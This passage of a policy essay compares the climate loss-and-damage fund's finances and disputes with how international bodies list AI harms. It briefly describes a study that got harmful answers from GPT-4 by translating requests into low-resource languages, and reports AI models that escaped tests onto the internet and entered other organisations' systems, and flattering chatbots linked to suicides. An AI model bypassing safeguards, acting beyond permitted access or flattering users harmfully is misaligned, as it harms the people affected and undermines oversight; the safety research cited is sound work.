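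The board has its legal seat in the Philippines, but the World Bank houses the fund's staff in Washington and holds its money as trustee. Developing countries resisted this arrangement because they feared it would make the fund less accountable to the climate talks. Developed countries argued that the Bank could get the fund running sooner and would attract larger contributions. The two sides settled on a four-year trial.

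Developed and developing countries also disagreed about what the fund was for. Developed countries wanted it to fill a few gaps left by other institutions, such as help for people who have to relocate, and only in the most vulnerable countries. Developing countries wanted it to pay for everything from relief in the weeks after a storm to reconstruction and slow changes like rising seas, in all developing countries. The rules list many possible uses and include a "focus on priority gaps", but the board has to work out what that means.

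For now, every developing country can apply, and the fund gives only grants. *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year* (Mersie, 2025) quotes the fund's director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong: "You don't have to borrow money to fix the problem you're not responsible for."

A government can ask for direct budget support, where the grant goes into its own budget instead of through a UN agency or development bank. Many developing countries wanted this because it leaves them in charge of the spending. But the fund's agreement with the World Bank requires recipients to have safeguards "functionally equivalent" to those of the big development banks, and the Bank has to be satisfied with how the board checks this. SLYCAN Trust's *Key Outcomes of the 8th meeting of the Board of the Fund* (2026) reports that the board approved rules for budget support in April 2026.

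Three months later the matter was still unresolved. Hong (2026), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role*, reports from unnamed sources that the Bank did not accept the board's method of checking. The dispute also held up a much smaller programme offering each country up to $250,000 to help prepare requests, because members could not agree on who should sign the agreements. Richard Sherman, the South African member, said the board would be "at a crisis point" if it did not resolve this.

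### The start-up phase

The board agreed in Barbados in April 2025 to spend $250 million on a first round of grants. Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reports that members from rich countries had brought the sum down from about $300 million. Each grant is worth $5 million to $20 million, and at least half of the money must go to small island states and the least developed countries.

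Governments could apply to the fund from December 2025 to 15 June 2026. They submitted 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, an average of about $15.9 million each. At that average, the initial $250 million would pay for about 16 projects, and the $92 million the board added in July would pay for five or six more. Roughly seven out of eight requests will therefore stay in the queue until there is new money.

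The staff had four requests totaling $77.4 million ready for the July meeting, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti. The board asked for a more varied "starter package" instead of considering them, and moved its next meeting from October to December to allow time for the work. According to Hong, developed countries had wanted to put off the approvals until the meeting after that, in March 2027. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas of Antigua and Barbuda objected that choosing a package would shut out projects members had not yet seen, and that the board was in this position only because it had too little money.

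### Pledges, payments and requests

Before a donor's money reaches a country, the donor announces a pledge, signs an agreement to pay it, and then pays, often in instalments. *From Plans to Action* (Mwale, Gaulin and White, 2026) gives the totals for May 2026, and *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) gives the World Bank's figures for July.

| Stage | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged by 27 contributors | $822.06 million | 13 May 2026 | Mwale and colleagues |
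| Covered by signed agreements | $592 million | 13 May 2026 | Mwale and colleagues |
| Paid in | $456.14 million | 13 May 2026 | Mwale and colleagues |
| Available to the fund | $474 million | 7 July 2026 | Palmuu |
| Requested by developing countries | $2.8 billion | 29 June 2026 | Hong |
| Set aside for start-up grants | $342 million | 10 July 2026 | Hong |
| Approved for particular projects | None | 10 July 2026 | Hong |
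| Paid to countries | None | 27 October 2026 | The Kathmandu Post |

Besides the $342 million for grants, the board has allocated $28 million for oversight fees and $7.5 million for the programme that helps countries apply. This leaves $96.5 million of the $474 million. Palmuu puts the remainder at "less than a million", but the article's figures don't support that. The fund expects donors to pay in about $48 million more in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028. The board's co-chairs have warned that the fund could run out of money by the end of 2027.

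The money counted as available includes $26.68 million in promissory notes, which are not yet cash. The World Bank's representative called them "good as cash". Sherman was less sure and alluded to the United Kingdom, which uses such notes and had halved its pledge to another climate fund earlier that year.

The United States promised $17.5 million, then withdrew from the fund in 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The immediate loss was small compared with the $111 million pledged by France and the $98 million pledged by Germany. But the fund now has to seek its next round of contributions without the largest historical emitter, and other donors have not made up for its absence. Governments pledged $661 million in Dubai in 2023. In 2025, Iceland, Japan, Latvia and Luxembourg made the only new pledges, which totaled $16 million (Climate Funds Update, 2026).

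### How much money countries need

The most commonly cited estimate comes from the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino, who put loss and damage in developing countries at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. They used economic models of climate damage and counted the damage that would remain after adaptation. The estimate depends on how fast the world warms, how much damage each degree does and how much adaptation people can afford, so even a single method gives a wide range.

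Climate Funds Update quotes a higher range, $447 billion to $894 billion. Both ends are 1.54 times those of Markandya and González-Eguino, which suggests that somebody restated the same estimate in more recent dollars. If so, the two ranges are not independent evidence. In July 2025, developing-country members of the fund's board used a third figure, about $395 billion for that year. It covers only economic damage, according to Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*, and nobody has a good way to include the loss of graves and homelands in such a total.

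Estimates of past losses are smaller than the forecasts. In 2023 Rebecca Newman and Ilan Noy estimated that climate change had caused $2.8 trillion in losses from extreme weather between 2000 and 2019, or about $140 billion a year. Their total includes rich countries, which the forecasts leave out, but excludes gradual harms such as sea-level rise. More than half of it is the value they assigned to lost lives, so a different value per life would change the total considerably.

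The fund was never going to cover all of these losses, because governments, households, insurers and aid agencies also pay for disasters. But the pledges fall far short whichever estimate is used. If losses are $290 billion a year, everything donors have pledged since 2023 would cover about one day of them.

### The 2026 floods in Nepal

On 26 August 2026, a mass of rock and ice broke off a mountain near the Nepal-Tibet border and sent floods down the Bhote Koshi and Trishuli valleys. The floods killed more than 1,400 people, and over 5,000 are missing. Awale, in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, reports that they also damaged or destroyed twelve hydropower plants, some still under construction.

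Nepal's finance and environment ministers wrote to the fund five days later. On 2 September, board members from Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and the least developed countries asked for an emergency meeting, according to Drilled's *Nepal Floods Put Climate Loss and Damage Fund to the Test*. The fund had no procedure for emergencies, and Nepal had missed the June deadline for requests. The board met on 22 October, eight weeks after the flood, and provisionally set aside $21.6 million. This covers the $20 million Nepal had asked for, which is the most a country can request for one project, and about $1.6 million in administrative costs.

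The decision did not release any money. The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) reports that Nepal must still submit a proposal for the board's approval, with no firm timetable. The Kathmandu Post's *After Nepal’s recent disaster, it wants to test whether COP31 can deliver* (2026) reports that the country has been borrowing to rebuild in the meantime.

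Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) compares the $20 million request with the government's preliminary estimate of $2.7 billion in physical damage and economic losses. The request is 0.4 per cent of the roughly $4.8 billion that the government estimated for recovery and reconstruction. Carbon Brief adds the two estimates to get 0.3 per cent, but this probably counts some things twice, since a destroyed bridge appears both as damage and as something to rebuild. Raju Pandit Chhetri, a Nepali climate negotiator, said the money was for rapid response and would be "a peanut" if spent on reconstruction.

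People disagree about how much warming contributed to the disaster. Drilled reports that scientists traced the avalanche largely to melting permafrost and retreating glaciers. Sceptics cited by Awale blame geology, and attribute the high death toll to recent building along a dangerous river. Both could be partly right, because warming can loosen a slope above a town built in a dangerous place. None of the reported conditions on the grant requires Nepal to settle the question, so the burden of proof that worries Toussaint has not arisen in this case.

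Board members from developed countries wanted to treat Nepal as an exception. The EU's Jan Dusík said the decision was "not a precedent" but that the board could learn from it. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh of Pakistan answered, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning." A year earlier, after a hurricane devastated part of Jamaica, the French co-chair had said the fund was not meant to provide a humanitarian response.

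Jamaica applied on time and was still waiting when the board set aside money for Nepal. If this sets a precedent for special meetings about disasters in the news, countries with slower or less visible losses may have to wait longer. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a statement by a campaign for larger contributions, calls for a permanent rapid-response system. This would partly solve the problem by giving every country the same rules, but it would need its own money so that emergencies didn't use up the funds other applicants are waiting for.

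### The dispute at COP31

The fund takes guidance from the COP, and in Antalya in November 2026 developing countries wanted to use that guidance to change how the fund works. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand wanted no new guidance. New Zealand thought new guidance was premature before the board had approved any requests.

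An early draft of the decision asked the board to prioritize procedures for rapid payment and to consider triggers, which are conditions for releasing money automatically after an extreme event. China wanted a deadline so that the next disaster would not require another extraordinary meeting. The EU called such instructions "micro-managing", and the officials chairing the talks removed them. The final decision welcomes the money for Nepal and encourages the board to draw lessons from it when designing the fund's long-term rules.

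The least developed countries also wanted the COP to call on developed countries for "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". A weaker version, which recognised the importance of adequate and predictable resources, was also dropped by the last night.

The Arab Group tried to have the text refer to paragraph 12 of the 2023 decision. That paragraph urges developed countries to continue their support and encourages others to give "on a voluntary basis". The Arab Group reads "voluntary" as applying only to the others, while donors regard all contributions as voluntary. The grammar allows both readings. Neither reading makes payment compulsory, because urging countries to pay does not oblige them to.

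Campaigners and some board members argue that developed countries already have a legal duty to pay into the fund, citing the articles of the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement that require these countries to provide climate finance. This argument is hard to make from the Paris Agreement, because its finance article omits loss and damage. The International Court of Justice's opinion does not establish this duty, because a state that owed reparation would owe it to the states it had injured, not to the fund.

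### Insurance as an alternative

Donors have often preferred insurance to a fund. The G7-backed Global Shield helps governments arrange money before a disaster, partly by subsidising premiums. Much of this insurance is "parametric", which means it pays when a measurement such as wind speed or rainfall passes an agreed level. Nobody has to inspect the damage, so the money can arrive within weeks. United Nations University's *Learning Matters* argues that such arrangements reduce the need to make emergency appeals or take money from other budgets, and expects some countries to ask the loss-and-damage fund to help pay for them.

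After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, Jamaica collected roughly $240 million from a Caribbean insurance pool and a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a strong enough storm strikes. The money arrived within months but covered under 3 per cent of the estimated $8.8 billion in physical damage. Dominica received about $19 million in insurance after Hurricane Maria in 2017, around 1.5 per cent of its losses. These shares are low mainly because governments buy only as much cover as they can afford, and usually want it for the first weeks of a crisis. They are still higher than the share of Nepal's losses that the fund may eventually pay.

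Parametric insurance can also fail when the measurement doesn't match what happened on the ground. Mersie recounts that a drought in Zambia caused obvious hardship without triggering a payout. "You cannot be too technical when people are actually dying," said Diong, who used to run the African Union's climate insurance agency.

Insurance works less well as a loss becomes more likely. If a storm has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing $10 million in damage to a harbour, the average loss is $200,000 a year, and an insurer has to charge at least that. If warming raises the chance to 1 in 10, the premium rises to at least $1 million. An island that will almost certainly lose its harbour to the sea cannot insure it for much less than the harbour is worth. Donors could pay the premium, but they would then be paying for the loss plus the insurer's costs.

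### Hollow win or new institution

Climate Funds Update warns, with good reason, that the fund could remain "a largely empty shell". Pledges have nearly stopped, aid budgets are shrinking, and at the July board meeting developed countries rejected a pledging event for 2026. A poorly funded institution may be worse than none for the countries that fought for it, because donors can cite it when asked what they are doing about loss and damage. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the adaptation funds give the worry some support. The Adaptation Fund, after two decades, still raises only a fraction of its modest annual target.

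The more hopeful view is that creating the fund was the hard part. Elizabeth Thompson, a board member from Barbados, told Mersie that for years people had treated the subject as "something impossible". Developing countries now have a permanent place to bring their claims and a record of 176 requests to show donors. In July they secured a commitment to look at ways of speeding up the first replenishment, the round of contributions due to start in 2027. Nepal's appeal showed that the board can depart from its timetable when enough members press for it.

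So far the fund has acquired rules, staff and a little flexibility, but its income has not grown with demand, partly because the 2022 deal obliged nobody to contribute. A fund for harm from AI would have the same problem unless the agreement that created it also fixed who paid and how much.

The 2027 replenishment will be a better test of the fund than the Nepal grant. If it raised another $800 million to cover four years, the fund could make about a dozen average-sized grants a year.

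## Which AI harms international bodies count

A fund for harm from AI would also need a list of the harms it covers. Climate negotiators could put off much of that decision, because floods, droughts and rising seas are all effects of a warmer climate. AI harms have much less in common, and international bodies have drawn up several different lists since 2023.

### Catastrophe, present harms and lost work

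No catastrophe from frontier AI, such as mass deaths from an AI-assisted bioweapon, has happened yet, so people who worry about one rely on forecasts and on tests of what models can do.

Many smaller harms are already occurring. Criminals use AI for fraud, and employers and government agencies use biased systems to decide who gets a job or a benefit. Models also fail more often in less-used languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert body, gives examples from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, in a sentence about a patient's drip, "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Building models can also harm the data workers who label and filter training material. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading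 descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI contractor.

Economic disruption includes the loss of outsourced work, as when a call centre in Manila loses its American client. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.8 million people. Governments could also lose revenue, since many depend on taxing wages and AI may shift income from workers to the owners of AI companies, who mostly live in other countries.

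Some harms fall under two of these headings because each heading uses a different criterion: size for catastrophe, timing for present harm, and what people lose for economic disruption. An AI-assisted attack on one hospital is a present harm, while a similar attack on a national power grid could be a catastrophe.

Weak performance in less-used languages can also help attackers anywhere. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By trying several languages for each request, they got harmful answers to 79 per cent of the requests, compared with under 1 per cent in English. Poor safeguards in Zulu were a problem for Zulu speakers, but they also let someone who spoke only English get dangerous instructions by using a translation app.

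### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 governments and the European Union agreed on the first international declaration about frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) calls issues such as fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important" and welcomes other forums' work on them. The governments and the EU focused their own joint agenda on frontier AI, especially cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that people cannot control. They promised to study these risks together, develop safety policies in their own countries and support an international research network. The declaration mentions employment only as an area where people already use AI.

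Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines took part, but Rwanda was the only least developed country there, and Singapore was the only member of AOSIS.

The Bletchley governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, covered general-purpose AI. It discussed cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but also fake content, bias, privacy, copyright, job losses, energy use, the concentration of the market in a few companies and the gap between countries in AI research.

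*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) covered less than the previous year's report. It concentrated on "emerging risks", according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. It dropped the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the research gap. It kept those on job losses, manipulation and the criminal use of AI-generated content, and added material on making societies more resilient, which corresponds to adaptation in the climate regime. The cuts mostly removed older problems that other bodies also study, rather than all non-catastrophic harms. Some of the problems removed, such as bias and unequal access to research, matter a great deal to poorer countries.

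An international advisory panel shapes the report's scope, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The panel's members come from countries including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so rich countries did not narrow the report by themselves. The United States is not on IISD's list. Both editions are reviews of the evidence, so neither commits any government to anything.

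The New Delhi summit of February 2026 had many more members and a very different subject. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, along with the EU and a UN agency that finances rural development. The countries include the United States, China, and small or poor states such as Fiji, the Maldives, Nepal and Mozambique. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "harm". It covers access to AI, skills, science, economic growth, energy efficiency and "security aspects", and its only response to job losses is a set of voluntary principles for retraining workers.

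Every initiative in the Delhi declaration is voluntary. This helps explain how the United States could endorse it even though the US delegation advocated "the rejection of global governance" at the same summit (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

### The UN's longer list

The UN panel, whose members come from every region, published its first report in July 2026. The report covers all three groups of harm. It discusses AI agents that break their instructions, models that find flaws in widely used software, sexual deepfakes, deaths that families have linked to chatbots, election interference, surveillance, and effects on wages and the environment.

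The coverage is still uneven. The report mentions data workers in only one item, near the end, on the global supply chain for AI, a topic the panel says needs further investigation. It has a chapter on the economy but no finding on outsourced services. Its evidence on job losses comes largely from the United States and Denmark. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Neither economy depends on providing outsourced services, such as call centres, to other countries. The panel warns that policy based on such evidence may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

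The panel's mandate prevents it from recommending policies, so its report contains no promises. The General Assembly confined the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military matters, so neither covers autonomous weapons.

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva the same month. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. They did not negotiate a text. Instead, the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw agreement emerging: that AI has great promise and broad social and economic implications, that gaps in computing power and skills are holding many countries back, that governments must protect human rights and especially children, and that nobody can govern AI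 alone. Harm to children is the only specific harm among the four points, which omit bioweapons, loss of control, fraud and unemployment.

Harm to children has also led to commitments elsewhere. Tanner and colleagues report that governments at the G7 summit in France in the summer of 2026 committed to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to age-appropriate systems. Such material crosses borders, nearly every country already treats it as a crime, and no government wants to be seen tolerating it. Bias and low pay for data workers also cross borders, but there is no similar agreement that they are crimes, and governments are less worried about being seen tolerating them.

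### Voluntary commitments in autumn 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September returned to the Bletchley subjects. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models. Companies should monitor each model for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make sure it does not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee the process. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to companies to "police yourselves".

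The clause on unintended hacking was a response to actual incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and then entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. So even a short text about catastrophe covered a present harm once companies had reported it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) begins with the benefits of safe and widely available AI. Its signatories then call the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. The signatories also promised outside testing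 "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Earlier, when the scientific panel published its report, he had urged governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). No government has yet committed to such a framework, and the countries drafting one would have to choose between the short list of harms in the autumn texts and the UN panel's long list.

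| Text | Harms named | Action promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Mainly cyber, biological and control risks; bias, privacy and deceptive content in passing | Joint research, national safety policies, more summits |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | All three groups | None |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | All three groups, with fewer present harms | None |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Almost none | Voluntary initiatives on access, skills and security |
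| UN panel report, July 2026 | All three groups | None |
| Global Dialogue summary, July 2026 | Harm to children; human rights in general | A second meeting in May 2027 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; unintended hacking | Company controls, audits and board oversight |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Risks from frontier models | Shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing, incident alerts |

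The longest lists of AI harms come from scientists, who have no power to make commitments. The specific controls that companies or governments have promised apply to developers of frontier models and amount to mitigation, and none of the promises covers repairing harm.

### What developing countries have asked for

Developing countries have not pressed very hard for repair either. Most of their joint requests concern the means to build, use and regulate AI. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing-country governments set up, asked for financing, measurable progress and capacity-building in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), its statement to the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports similar calls for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The global AI fund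 that Guterres supports would serve the same purpose.

African governments have written more about AI harms than most other governments. The African Union's 2024 *Continental AI Strategy* discusses biased systems, disinformation, job losses and the threat to African languages and Indigenous knowledge, but the remedies it proposes are mainly laws and investment within Africa. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from public, private and charitable sources. They presented it as money for development, not as compensation.

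China negotiates alongside developing countries at the UN but is also one of the two main producers of frontier AI. In July 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. The resolution also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which is consistent with China's objections to American controls on chip exports. A Chinese company that sells models in Africa has no obvious interest in a rule making producers pay for the harm their models cause there.

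India's technology and outsourcing firms employ more than five million people, so India could lose more than almost any other country if AI automates office work. Yet it hosted the summit whose declaration says the least about harm, perhaps because those firms hope to sell AI services.

The leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, came closer to a claim for payment in July 2025, when they called for fair remuneration for people whose work companies use to train AI. This would pay people for the use of their work but would not help victims of fraud. Concern about grave dangers also extends beyond rich countries. In 2023, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a subject the General Assembly later excluded from the panel's mandate.

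Campaigners have asked for firmer limits than most governments have. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members include Research ICT Africa and the Media Foundation for West Africa, wanted the Dialogue to base its agenda on international law and human rights. After the meeting, civil society groups asked for outright bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. These groups evidently wanted to address both present harms and catastrophic risks.

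None of these documents contains an AI equivalent of the 1991 AOSIS proposal, which named the payers, set a formula and defined the harm. The island states could point to a loss that was certain to come and that others had caused, while most developing countries still see AI mainly as something they lack.

### Whether catastrophe should come first

The case for putting catastrophe first begins with scale. Suppose AI-enabled fraud and bias seriously harm 10 million people a year, and frontier AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a billion. Catastrophe would then kill an average of a million people a year. Anyone who considers a death more than ten times as bad as losing one's savings or being wrongly refused a benefit should worry more about catastrophe. People who also count the future generations lost if everyone died would reach that conclusion at much lower odds.

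Catastrophe is also harder to reverse. If a biased system denies someone a pension, the government can repay that person and then fix or scrap the system, but it cannot recall an engineered virus. Regulators can also learn from their mistakes about present harms, whereas a sufficiently bad catastrophe would leave them no chance to apply what they learned.

The argument about who can act may matter most for an international agreement. Kenya can set a minimum wage for data workers and the Philippines can retrain former call-centre workers, but neither can make a company in San Francisco test whether its next model could help someone build bioweapons. The UN panel counts 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, and 91 per cent of notable models came from private companies. On this view, negotiators should spend their limited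 time on harms that only a few governments and companies can prevent, and leave the rest to national law. Poor countries would benefit too. The panel considers them disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because they are less able to withstand it.

Opponents of the catastrophe-first view accept much of this argument but object that the comparison of scale depends on a probability nobody knows. If the yearly chance of killing a billion people is 1 in 100,000, the average toll falls to 10,000 deaths a year, and a death would have to be a thousand times as bad as the other harms for the ranking to hold. The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks by non-state groups. Defenders of the catastrophe-first view reply that waiting for better evidence could mean acting too late, a problem the panel calls the "evidence dilemma".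 This is a good reason to act on uncertain risks, but it does not show that they outweigh known harms.

Many present harms are also outside the control of the governments whose citizens suffer them. Eritrea cannot retrain an American model that mistranslates Tigrinya. Most countries, in the panel's words, depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". Even Kenya has limited control over data work, because a contractor can move to Uganda to avoid a higher minimum wage. According to UN Trade and Development figures cited by the panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The shortage of actors able to address the harm is therefore a reason for international action on language failures, as it is for bioweapons.

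Smaller harms can also provide evidence about larger ones. According to allegations in several court cases, chatbots that flatter their users have encouraged people to kill themselves. The panel classes both this flattery and loss of control as alignment failures, meaning that the system's behaviour has diverged from what people want of it. A regime that kept no record of harmful flattery would therefore know less about loss of control.

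The scale and irreversibility of a catastrophe seem to justify making its prevention the first priority of controls on frontier developers, unless one thinks its probability is extremely low. They give much less reason to leave language failures out of an agreement, since only the developers can fix those too. Whether a longer agenda would weaken efforts to prevent catastrophe is a separate question.

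### Whose harms get recorded

Governments cannot count harms that nobody reports, and most of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking countries. Higher trust in AI in poorer countries may not mean that people there have less to complain about. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. In emerging economies 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, against 39 per cent in advanced ones. The survey was online, so in poorer countries it reached an unusually educated and well-connected part of the population.

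The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries suggests another explanation. About half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Someone who has hardly heard of AI is unlikely to blame it when a lender's software rejects her loan application. Attitude surveys are therefore weak evidence of how much harm is occurring.

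Asking people about a particular harm works better. UNICEF and two partner organisations asked children directly, and the UN panel cites the resulting estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that takes reports of abuse material, identified just over 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The first figure counts children and the second counts files that analysts examined, but a regulator who saw only the second would still badly underestimate the problem.

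Databases of AI incidents miss even more. Stanford University's AI Index reports 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. The UNICEF estimate includes about 3,300 children for each of those incidents. This ratio doesn't measure how many cases the database missed, because a single entry can cover thousands of victims, but the gap is too large for such entries to explain much of it.

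Where an incident happens affects its chance of being recorded. The AI Incident Database's editors and the software behind the OECD's incident monitor both work mainly from news stories and draw heavily on the English-language press. A chatbot's mistake in Toronto can make the news within a day, while a wrong dose in a Tigrinya leaflet may never reach a reporter. Incidents involving famous people are more likely to be recorded, since presidents attract coverage almost anywhere. The panel's figures on political deepfakes show this, with researchers finding 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024.

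New reporting rules could worsen the imbalance at first. The EU will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems there to report serious incidents. This should produce much better records of harm in Europe, but no records of harm that the same products cause in Ghana. An AI fund that paid out according to recorded incidents would then favour countries with good records, much as a climate fund that required attribution studies would have turned away the survivors of the Lake Kivu floods.

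Safety tests depend less on reporters, because researchers can run the same test in any language. In 2025, government AI institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, tested two models with openly published weights in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People and another AI model then graded the answers. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, though the difference varied with the language and the kind of harm. The human and automated graders sometimes disagreed, which makes it harder to test hundreds of languages cheaply.

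That gap is much smaller than the one the Brown researchers found in 2023, but the two studies are hard to compare. The Brown team deliberately attacked a different model and chose languages with very little text online. The joint test covered ten of the more than 7,000 languages in use worldwide, and most of the ten have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of written material. Kiswahili was the only African language in the 2025 test, and nobody tested Tigrinya. The UN panel cites recent studies in which the difference in performance between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing.

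## The case for a wider AI agenda, premise by premise

The climate negotiations suggest an argument for covering more than catastrophe in an AI agreement:

1. A regime limited to prevention leaves out the harms that matter most to its weaker members.
2. Leaving those harms out cost the climate regime trust and agreement.
3. Admitting them did not weaken emissions cuts.
4. An AI regime would be like the climate regime in the relevant respects.

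So an AI agreement should provide for adaptation and repair from the start.

This argument is a reconstruction from several authors, each of whom defends part of it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* comes closest to the first premise. It argues that wealthy people who frame AI as an existential risk try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", though it doesn't dismiss existential risk entirely. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, supports part of the third premise. It calls the choice between preventing shocks and absorbing them a false one, and warns people in AI safety not to repeat the climate movement's mistake. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, draws on the history of the COPs to call for binding agreements to "control, limit,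 or adapt to" advanced AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led organisation, makes safety the top objective but treats inclusiveness as a condition for any cooperation between countries.

The claim about lost trust and the step from adaptation to internationally funded repair are reconstructed from what island states and the G77 have said about climate. The fourth premise compares AI with climate change, and the argument fails without it even if the first three are true.

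### Which harms matter most

The first premise could be about the harms people worry about most or the harms that would hurt them most. Decent evidence supports the claim about worry. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64 per cent of people named job loss as a concern and 27 per cent named AI that escapes human control, the lowest share for any concern. It also reports first-hand that the loudest applause at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 was for a call to action on children.

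But people in powerful countries have similar worries. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that Americans considered AI much more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than existential ones. A treaty limited to catastrophe would therefore also leave out what worries many voters in the United States, its strongest member.

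The premise is doubtful as a claim about which harms would hurt weaker countries most. An engineered virus would probably do the most damage in places with the fewest hospitals. In the climate talks, some of the weakest states have treated prevention as a matter of survival. At COP31 the Marshall Islands, which has as strong a claim to repair as any country, refused a text that did not mention fossil fuels. Its climate envoy, Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, told delegates, "We will not compromise our future to benefit fossil fuel interests", according to AFP's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026).

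The argument needs only a weaker premise, that prevention leaves out harms that matter greatly to weaker members and that they cannot deal with alone. This is hard to deny, since Eritrea cannot fix the way an American model handles Tigrinya. But most developing countries have asked for access to AI, and hardly any have asked for repair. To win their support, drafters would probably start with computing power and training, which the argument's conclusion does not mention.

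### What exclusion cost the climate regime

The second premise is easiest to support with evidence from the years when loss and damage had no place of its own in the talks. Negotiators used up time and goodwill in the disputes in Doha and Warsaw, and in the 2022 struggle to get the subject onto an agenda.

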